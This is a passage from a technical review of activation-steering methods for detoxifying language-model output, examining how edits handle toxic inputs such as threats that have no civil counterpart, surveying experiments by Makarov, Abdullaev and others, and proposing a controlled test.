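Much of this recovery comes from not editing at all. With p = 0.7, the two-sided gate's average g was 85% on TruthfulQA, 7% on GSM8K and nearly zero on MMLU. GSM8K and MMLU are easy to recognize, because their prompts contain several worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts don't. On two sets of factual questions in the same format as TruthfulQA, the average g was 50% and 31%. The nearest-neighbor gate is sensitive to its settings. In another series of runs, raising the percentile for R from 98 to 99.5 lifted the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut GSM8K from 47.5% to 11.6%. The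 two-sided gate's results changed more gradually as its cutoff varied.

These results are strong evidence that a gate can protect unrelated tasks, but they don't cover missing counterparts. TruthfulQA supplies both true and false answers to the same questions, so every false answer used for fitting has a counterpart. Dalili and colleagues also tested COBRAS on toxicity, where unmatched mass is more likely, but without a gate.

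### Whether COBRAS can detect a missing counterpart

The nearest-neighbor gate does not use the target, so whether a threat in the source set has a counterpart there makes no difference to how it is edited. Threats normally get the full edit, unless they form a small, isolated group. If 20 of 2,000 toxic comments are threats, each threat's 32nd nearest neighbor has to be some other kind of comment, and the threats may then lie beyond R and go unedited. With 60 threats, the 32nd neighbor can be another threat, so they get the full edit as usual.

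COBRAS's own gate might do better, since S₊ is small for a state far from the target. But the way COBRAS fits its weights works against this. The argument that follows is an inference from the equations, not a result that Dalili and colleagues state. The plan's row sums require every undesired example to send out its full share of mass:

φⱼ Σᵢ ψᵢ exp(−d(sⱼ, tᵢ)²/(2ε)) = 1/N.

If example j is far from every desired example, the sum is small, so φⱼ has to be large. Now suppose the gate used the same bandwidth as the plan, b = ε. The sum would then equal S₊(sⱼ), which gives S₊(sⱼ) = 1/(Nφⱼ). The other sum, S₋(sⱼ), is at least φⱼ, because example j is at distance zero from itself. Therefore

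S₋(sⱼ)·S₊(sⱼ) ≥ 1/N

for every undesired example, however far it is from the target. The large weight would cancel the distance, and an isolated threat could never get a very poor support score. The constraint that forces threats into the target during fitting would also hide their isolation from the gate.

The published settings avoid most of this cancellation, because Dalili and colleagues set b to ε/256. Consider an undesired example with no close neighbors of its own kind, and let D be its distance to the one desired example that dominates both sums. The weights then cancel to leave

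u = ln N + 255·D²/(2ε).

Without the raised weight, the factor would be 256, so the fit reduces the distance penalty by less than half a percent. This agrees with Dalili and colleagues' proof that, as b shrinks, 2b·u approaches the sum of the squared distances to the nearest undesired example and the nearest desired one. The formula is exact only for fitted examples and a fully converged plan, but the gate scores new prompts and the software stops after five rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm.

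So the COBRAS score depends on the target only through distance. The next table applies several gates to the line example and to the earlier variant in which the civil complaints are at 7 and the civil questions at 11. In both versions, a gate should edit A and B and leave U alone. The COBRAS calculation uses the small-b limit and p = 0.7, and assumes that the reference prompts have the same mix of groups as the source.

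| Gate | Edited when the targets are at 1 and 5 | Edited when the targets are at 7 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| AcT's source range | A, B and U | A, B and U |
| Comparison of two Gaussians | A and U | A and B |
| Within 5 of the source center | A and B | A and B |
| Nearest undesired examples | A, B and U | A, B and U |
| COBRAS | A and B almost fully, U at about 33% strength | B and U fully, A at about 70% strength |

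In the first version, COBRAS weakens the edit on the threats, as it should. In the second version, it weakens the edit on the complaints, which have a counterpart 7 units away. It fully edits the threats, which are only 1 unit from the civil questions. Partial transport failed on the second version for the same reason. The limit on distance from the center handles both versions correctly only because the threats lie far from the rest of the source.

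### Building a gate for missing counterparts

A gate needs information about meaning to recognize these cases, and existing methods could use that information if someone supplied it. For DSAS, a researcher could read the source comments, move those without a counterpart into the control set and retrain the classifier, so that the gate learns to leave threats unedited. For CAST, the researcher could fit a condition vector for threats and use it to switch off the toxicity edit or trigger a different one. Nobody appears to have tested either change for this purpose.

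It is also possible to keep the two checks separate and multiply their results:

g(x) = (probability that x resembles the source) × (probability that x has a counterpart).

A classifier that predicts whether a comment can be detoxified, like the one proposed for the ParaDetox data, could supply the second factor.

Even a good classifier would make many mistakes on rare groups. Suppose 60 of 2,000 toxic comments are threats, and a detector catches 90% of the threats but also flags 5% of the other comments. It flags 54 threats and 97 other comments, so almost two thirds of the flagged comments are not threats. How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a flagged comment.

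### What to do with an unmatched state

Leaving a hidden state unedited preserves the comment's meaning, and a wrongly flagged comment is no more toxic than before. But if the unmatched behavior is the harmful one, leaving it alone defeats the purpose of the edit. Suppose the edit works perfectly on the 85% of toxic comments that have counterparts and skips the other 15%, which include every threat. If all the comments started out equally toxic, average toxicity would fall by 85% even though all the threats remained. This choice suits text that people label toxic but that does little harm, such as jokes between friends that depend on an insult.

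One option is to send unmatched source states to the nearest target states. Full matching already does this, and it suits an operator who wants only civil output. But the loss can go unnoticed. If a model is summarizing messages for a moderator, an edit that turns a threat into a civil question hides the threat from the moderator, who needs to see it.

An edit may also remove the source behavior without producing the target behavior. In a demonstration by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the source sentences were about bananas and the target sentences were all refusals. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with gated edits never refused. One version continued with cheese, another with apples and pears, and a third with text about numbered files. These are single examples from three steering methods, so they show only that this can happen.

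*Editing one direction only.* The edit could change only the part of the hidden state that tracks toxicity. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes Angular Steering, which rotates the state within a two-dimensional plane. One variant does so only when the state already points toward the chosen feature. The fixed gate of Fereidouni and colleagues also narrows the edit by skipping uninformative coordinates. Narrowing an edit doesn't necessarily weaken it, since this gate, used without the Gaussian comparison, improved the results of the token-level methods in six of eight settings.

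For a threat, however, the harm is part of the content. If rude wording has a separate direction, changing it may produce a politely worded threat. The edit could also combine the content of a threat with the tone of a civil comment, a mix the model seldom encounters, which would make the continuation hard to predict. Changing only the wording makes more sense for an insult attached to some other point, but that kind of comment usually has a counterpart anyway.

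The model can stop and defer by refusing, warning the user or passing the case to a person. Lee and colleagues show that a gate can trigger a refusal, and that reversing its comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one permitted subject, such as health. This also worked for request categories absent from the training data, though it worked better when the permitted subject was clearly distinct from the others. Deferring doesn't require a counterpart in the target, so it avoids inventing a meaning for the threat.

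The drawback of refusal is false alarms. With the detector above, the model would refuse 97 comments that aren't threats to stop 54 that are, and CAST's failures on mathematics show how much worse a badly calibrated gate can be. Refusal also works poorly for some uses. A chatbot can decline to continue a threat, but a translation system that refuses to translate one may leave its user unaware of the danger.

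For threats, deferring seems the best choice where a person can review the flagged cases, because either leaving a threat unedited or disguising it can cause harm. A pure insult has less content to lose, so mapping it to the nearest civil remark may be good enough.

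## What experiments on steered language models show

Most evidence that unmatched mass does damage comes from images, cells and worked examples. A direct test on a language model would vary the share of source text without a counterpart, hold everything else fixed, and score inputs with and without counterparts separately. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to do this. Several studies come close, the most thorough being Makarov's October 2026 comparison of clustered edits with DiM.

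### Clustered edits against a single vector

Makarov steered Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B using the 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments described earlier. The models then continued 3,000 toxic prompts by up to 50 tokens each, always choosing the most likely next token. The classifier toxic-bert scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Without an edit, the mean score was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.213 for Granite. DiM fitted on single tokens lowered these scores to 0.025 and 0.050 at strength α = 3, so a better edit could reduce them further by at most those amounts.

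CHaRS with its default settings did no better than DiM. Makarov ran the released CHaRS code and compared it with adding DiM, both at every layer. Before the run, Makarov defined equivalence as a difference of less than 10% for toxicity and less than 2% for perplexity. The two methods were equivalent in all eight tests (two models, two strengths, two measures). In a separate comparison at a single layer with α = 2, they produced identical text for about half of the prompts. Because its edits are this close to DiM's, CHaRS treats threats as DiM does, regardless of what its transport plan does with them.

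The plan can matter only if the routing is sharper. Makarov's "selective" map works on single tokens, with 32 clusters, a nearly exact plan, and a tenth of the default routing bandwidth. The table shows how much more or less toxicity several edits left than DiM did at α = 3. Each edit is compared with a DiM fitted on the same kind of data, either comment averages or single tokens.

| Edit at one layer | Gemma | Granite |
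|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | +1% |
| Selective map, 32 clusters | −39% | −61% |
| Selective map, 4 clusters | −31% | −18% |
| Nearly constant map from the same 32 clusters | −30% | −29% |

With two other random starts for the clustering, the 32-cluster map still left at least 37% less toxicity than DiM on Gemma and 51% less on Granite. The number of continuations with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite, out of 3,000. At equal strength, the selective map produced less fluent text than DiM, but when DiM was made strong enough to match the map's toxicity, its text was less fluent than the map's. The advantage also held when the models' weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits.

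The result is better supported for Granite than for Gemma. The advantage also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but with only one on Gemma, and only at α = 3. Makarov also chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts. The gain may come largely from removing profanity and slurs, which would do little to reduce threats made in ordinary words.

The gain is hard to attribute to treating tokens differently, because the map in the last row of the table gives almost every token the same displacement and still beats DiM. That displacement is close to the plain average of the 32 cluster displacements, (1/32)·ΣDᵢ, whereas DiM is the average weighted by cluster size. Weighting the clusters equally amounts to changing their shares of the source before fitting, so that small clusters count for more. The gain is therefore some evidence that source composition affects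 an edit, though Makarov changed the weights of all the clusters at once and didn't check which of them had counterparts in the target.

Changing only the plan had a much larger effect. Makarov kept the selective map's clusters and routing but raised the entropy setting to the value in the CHaRS code. This blurred the plan, so each source cluster spread its mass over about 24 to 28 target clusters instead of about two. At α = 3, the text collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. The share of distinct four-word sequences in a continuation, about 0.9 under DiM, fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. At a tenth of that entropy setting, the text was no more repetitive than DiM's.

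The collapse has a plausible geometric explanation. A fully blurred plan sends every cluster to the target mean, so each displacement cancels the differences between its cluster and the others. On the prompts, the part of the displacement perpendicular to DiM was about 0.3 to 0.4 times DiM's length with the sharp plan and 0.7 to 0.9 times with the blurred one. Makarov suggests that this larger perpendicular part may break the text, but did not test the idea.

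The collapse confirms that bad pairings can ruin an edit when routing is sharp and the strength is high. Unmatched mass also causes bad pairings, but it would usually affect a smaller part of the source. The usual measures did not detect the collapse, and a study that measured only toxicity and perplexity could have reported the broken edit as a success. On Gemma, median perplexity improved from 7.0 at α = 2 to 6.5 at α = 3 as the text got worse, because loops of short words are easy to predict. On Granite at α = 2, the blurred plan left 36% less toxicity than the sharp one.

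The averaging identity holds over the fitting data, and Makarov also tested prompts whose tokens filled the clusters in different proportions. The selective map's average displacement differed from DiM by 5% to 13% of DiM's length over the toxic comments used for fitting, and by 17% to 22%, mostly perpendicular to DiM, over the prompts. The displacement for a cluster that is rare in the fitting data can therefore matter much more in use if that cluster is common among the prompts.

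At α = 2, toxicity was more than 0.05 lower with the selective map than with DiM on 5.9% of Gemma's prompts and 10.2% of Granite's, but more than 0.05 higher on 4.5% and 7.0%. Makarov also measured how similar each continuation was to its prompt, the study's closest proxy for retained meaning. At α = 2 and 3, the selective map's continuations were more similar to their prompts than those from a DiM edit that reduced toxicity equally, but usually less similar than those from a DiM edit of equal strength. Nobody has sorted these prompts by whether they have counterparts. Labeling the ones on which the selective map did worse would be an easy first check.

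### The gains that CHaRS reported

Abdullaev and colleagues reported that CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT did on three models. They sampled continuations of 1,000 prompts and applied the edits layer by layer. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations according to a trained classifier, then according to a language model acting as judge.

| Model | Unedited | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
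|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.9 / 10.8 | 0.67 / 4.6 | 0.53 / 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.8 / 14.6 | 1.93 / 7.7 | 1.23 / 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 / 10.3 | 1.80 / 6.1 | 1.03 / 5.0 |

The gains on the two larger models look substantial. On Gemma, the difference measured by the classifier is between one and two continuations in 1,000, and the spreads over repeated runs overlap. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly higher with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on all three models, for example 9.85 against 9.32 on Llama.

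These results don't contradict Makarov's, because Abdullaev and colleagues did not compare CHaRS with DiM on toxicity. As Makarov points out, Rodríguez and colleagues had already reported 0.54% toxic continuations on Gemma-2-2B from adding DiM at every layer, nearly the same as CHaRS's 0.53%, though in separate experiments. Makarov also found no advantage over Linear-AcT on Gemma or Granite, but used different decoding and a smaller fitting set, and did not test Llama or Qwen, so clusters may still help on those models.

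Neither study varied what the toxic set contained. Jigsaw comments include threats, so the toxic set probably contained behaviors with no counterpart in the target in every comparison. None of the comparisons can therefore separate the effect of those behaviors from the effect of the method.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An edit that works well on average can have the opposite effect on many inputs, and these may be the inputs without counterparts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how often this reversal happens, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as a willingness to be corrected, and the other does not. The steering vector was the difference in means (DiM) between the hidden states at the two answers. For each question, they tracked how the model's preference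 for the answer showing the trait changed with the strength of the edit.

In several datasets, steering reduced that preference for almost half of the questions. In datasets where steering worked poorly overall, the questions often fell into two groups that responded differently, and in some datasets steering shifted one group in the wrong direction. Steering mostly worked poorly on the same datasets for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, so the cause probably lies more in the data than in either model.

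Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. The measure records only a change in preference, so the model may still have given the intended answer to some of the questions where steering had the opposite effect.

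Steering fails on a third of the inputs, but unmatched mass is unlikely to be the reason, because the data come in pairs. Each question has an answer without the trait and one with it, so every source state has a counterpart in the target, as false answers do in TruthfulQA. Since the unmatched mass is practically zero, other causes must be enough to produce this many failures.

Tan and colleagues identified one such cause, the labels on the answer choices. In some datasets, a vector worked much better when the trait's answer was labeled "A" than "B", or the reverse, and "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. The researchers had already balanced the labels in the fitting data, so rebalancing would not help. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some traits might have no linear representation in the model, or might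 combine several separate behaviors.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between paired states pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of states overlapped less along the steering vector. Suppose half of the source needs a displacement of +3 and the other half needs −1. DiM moves everything by +1, which is the wrong direction for the second half, even though both halves have counterparts. A clustered edit could in principle move each half correctly, but it can't supply a missing counterpart, however the clusters are chosen.

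Edits are also applied to inputs unlike those used to fit them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering effects in Tan and colleagues' tests were consistently smaller when added instructions encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors carried over best when the model already showed the behavior without steering. Dalili and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier adaptive methods did not check whether the fitting data supported an edit to a given input.

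*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliably three methods work across up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of different layers, and the other two extract a vector representing a task. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. None of the methods fits a source distribution to a target, and the results are counts of models rather than inputs, so they are little evidence about source behaviors that have no counterpart in the target.

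Failures on individual inputs are therefore weak evidence that the source contains behaviors with no counterpart in the target. Such behaviors could still add to the failures in unpaired data, such as toxic comments. To detect this, a study would have to show that failures become rarer after adding the missing counterparts to the target, or after fitting the edit without the source text that lacks them.

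### Giving some toxic comments more weight

*Steering by Influence* changes the composition of the source more deliberately. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if training gave one example more weight. For toxicity, the method scores each toxic comment by how much it would strengthen the model's preference for toxic over non-toxic completions. Higher-scoring comments get a larger share of the source distribution, and these shares can differ between layers.

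The study applied the weights to AcT and to LinEAS, which fits similar maps but trains the edits at all layers together. In each pair of figures below, the first is for equal weights and the second for influence weights.

| Model and edit | Continuations judged toxic | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, AcT | 8.3% / 3.1% | 52.4% / 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | 9.5% / 1.8% | 52.0% / 52.0% |
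| Llama-3.2-3B, unedited | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AcT | 25.7% / 17.7% | 51.7% / 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | 10.1% / 5.2% | 55.4% / 55.4% |

Influence weights reduced toxicity in all four comparisons. With LinEAS they did not lower MMLU accuracy, but with AcT they lowered Llama's accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing. In another test, which aimed to make the model write about objects such as balloons, the weights applied to the target examples instead. Llama mentioned the object in 2.9% of continuations when edited using AcT with influence weights, compared with 25.1% with equal weights and 3.5% without an edit. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24 to about 185,000.

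These results confirm that the composition of the fitting data can drastically change an edit even when its formula stays the same. They don't establish whether unmatched mass is harmful, because influence measures how strongly a comment expresses toxicity, not whether it has a civil equivalent. The weights could even increase the unmatched share if threats and pure insults are the most influential comments. In the original one-dimensional example, doubling the weight of the threats raises their share from 20% to 33% and moves DiM from −0.2 to −1.33, further from the correct +1. A toxicity score might still improve then, and the study did not measure whether continuations kept the point of the prompt.

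Influence could be useful for detecting missing counterparts, though, since it draws on information that distance lacks. The ranking of comments by influence correlated only weakly (0.32) with their ranking by the hidden states' position along the toxic direction. To confirm this, someone would have to check the influence scores against human labels of which comments have counterparts.

### Robots that cannot lift

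The clearest apparent case of a missing counterpart comes from robotics. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) steered two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. To slow the arm, it took hidden states from the fastest movements as the source and from the slowest as the target, then computed an entropic transport plan with full row and column sums. At run time, the method finds the source example nearest to the current state and looks up that example's destination. A classifier turns the edit off if the movement is already slow.

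Moving states all the way to their destinations changed the behavior but sometimes made the robot fail its task. Khayatan and colleagues therefore moved them only halfway (α = 0.5). On a set of long tasks, this slowed the arm, and the success rate fell from 96% to 90%. Constant shifts, including DiM, were unreliable. Attempts to raise the speed and attempts to lower it often changed it in the same direction.

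Success fell further with an edit meant to reduce the arm's vertical movement. In tasks that required putting an object into a basket, the arm stayed too low to lift the object in. Unlike a fast reach, which has a slow equivalent, a lift has no equivalent without vertical movement. As with a threat, the edit removes a property that is part of the action's content.

Khayatan and colleagues expected the failure because the task often requires this kind of movement. Any edit that kept the arm low would cause it, however the edit was fitted, so the experiment doesn't show that full matching was to blame. It does show that the loss can be obvious when success is clearly defined, as it is when an object has to end up in a basket. A toxicity score doesn't give such a clear sign that a task has failed.

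Control was weakest on the most varied set of tasks, which included pushing objects and operating a stove as well as picking things up. A varied set is more likely to contain movements without counterparts, but it also has fewer examples of each movement and needs more kinds of displacement. Fitting on many tasks at once gave steadier results than fitting on one. The larger samples may have included counterparts that smaller ones missed, but more data improves most estimates anyway.

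### How closely each study tests the claim

None of these studies measured the unmatched mass in its fitting data, so the second column of the table is a judgment based on how each study collected its data.

| Study | Unmatched mass in the fitting data | What the study varied | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makarov | Probably some | Clusters, plan, routing | Indirect: bad pairings can break text |
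| Abdullaev and colleagues | Probably some | Steering method | Weak |
| Tan and colleagues; Braun and colleagues | Practically none | Dataset, prompt | Evidence that other causes are enough |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Does not apply | Model | None |
| *Steering by Influence* | Probably some | Weights of examples | Indirect: composition matters |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Probably some, for vertical movement | Strength, variety of tasks | Suggestive, but not about text |

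### An experiment that would test it directly

A good test would use a category whose counterparts the researcher can add or remove. Threats don't allow this, but a topic does. The ParaDetox data contain toxic sentences with civil rewrites, so one could set aside all the pairs about, say, sport, and take 2,000 pairs about other subjects as the base. The experiment then needs three kinds of fitting data:

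| Condition | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 toxic sentences on other subjects | Their rewrites |
| Counterparts present | The same sentences plus toxic sentences about sport | The rewrites of both |
| Counterparts missing | The same sentences plus toxic sentences about sport | Only the rewrites on other subjects |

Adding 105, 222 or 500 sentences about sport makes them 5%, 10% or 20% of the source. If topic is one of the properties to preserve, the unmatched mass u in the last condition equals the share of sentences about sport. The last two conditions have identical sources, so the source's greater variety alone can't explain a difference between them.

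For DiM, one can calculate the difference in advance. Let m′ be the mean of the rewrites on other subjects and s′ the mean of the rewrites about sport. Removing the sport rewrites from the target changes DiM by

u(m′ − s′).

This vector points away from sport. At u = 0.2, the edit pushes every input, whatever its subject, an extra fifth of the distance from the sport rewrites to the others. The experiment would show whether a push of that size harms the text.

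Other edits should respond differently as u grows. In the line example, suppose the target contains civil complaints and civil questions in the source's ratio of 5 to 3. Without threats, every source state should move by +1. As the share of threats increases, the average displacements become:

| Share of threats | DiM, all groups | Full transport, complaints | Full transport, insulting questions | Full transport, threats |
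|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| 5% | +0.58 | +1 | +0.65 | −5 |
| 10% | +0.15 | +1 | +0.26 | −5 |
| 20% | −0.70 | +1 | −0.67 | −5 |

Partial transport that moves a mass of 1 − u would keep complaints and questions at +1 in every row. Real hidden states won't reproduce these numbers, but experiments can test the pattern. DiM should get worse for every group, and full transport should harm some groups much more than others. Partial transport should change little for groups with counterparts, provided the unmatched sentences have the highest transport costs.

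The experiment should therefore compare DiM, Linear-AcT, a clustered map with a sharp plan and narrow routing, and the same map with a partial plan. CHaRS with default settings would add little because it follows DiM so closely. The clustered maps need enough clusters for sport to have its own, and the researcher should check this before generating text. The main runs should use α = 1 to avoid overshooting.

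The test inputs should include 500 new toxic sentences about sport, 500 about other subjects and 500 civil sentences, with separate results for each group. A rate measured on 500 inputs has a standard error of at most about 2.2 percentage points. Three measurements are needed:

- *Displacement.* For a sentence with a known rewrite, the right displacement is the rewrite's hidden state minus the original's, averaged over tokens. The error is the edit's displacement minus this.
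- *Retained meaning.* An open-ended continuation has no correct content to compare with. The steered model should instead restate each sentence, and people who don't know which edit produced the text should judge whether it keeps the claim and the subject.
- *Toxicity.* At least one classifier should have learned from data other than the fitting set, and people should check a sample, along with a measure of repetition to catch broken text.

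The unedited model should serve as a baseline on the same task. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with different topics, samples and random starts for the clustering. The harm depends on where the unmatched group lies, so results from a single topic could overstate or understate it.

If sentences about subjects other than sport lose more meaning as u grows, but only when the counterparts are missing, unmatched mass is the likely cause. If they lose as much when the counterparts are present, the added variety is probably the cause. If only the sport sentences are damaged, the edit confines the error to the unmatched group, and a gate might be enough to prevent it. If the displacements change as predicted but the text doesn't get worse, later layers can tolerate errors of that size.

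A second round should replace sport with threats and pure insults, which cannot have counterparts in a target. They should affect the other sentences much as a missing topic would if it had the same share and a similar position among the hidden states. A low toxicity score would not be enough to show that the edit succeeded on the threats themselves, so raters would also have to record whether a reader can still tell from the restated text that someone made a threat.
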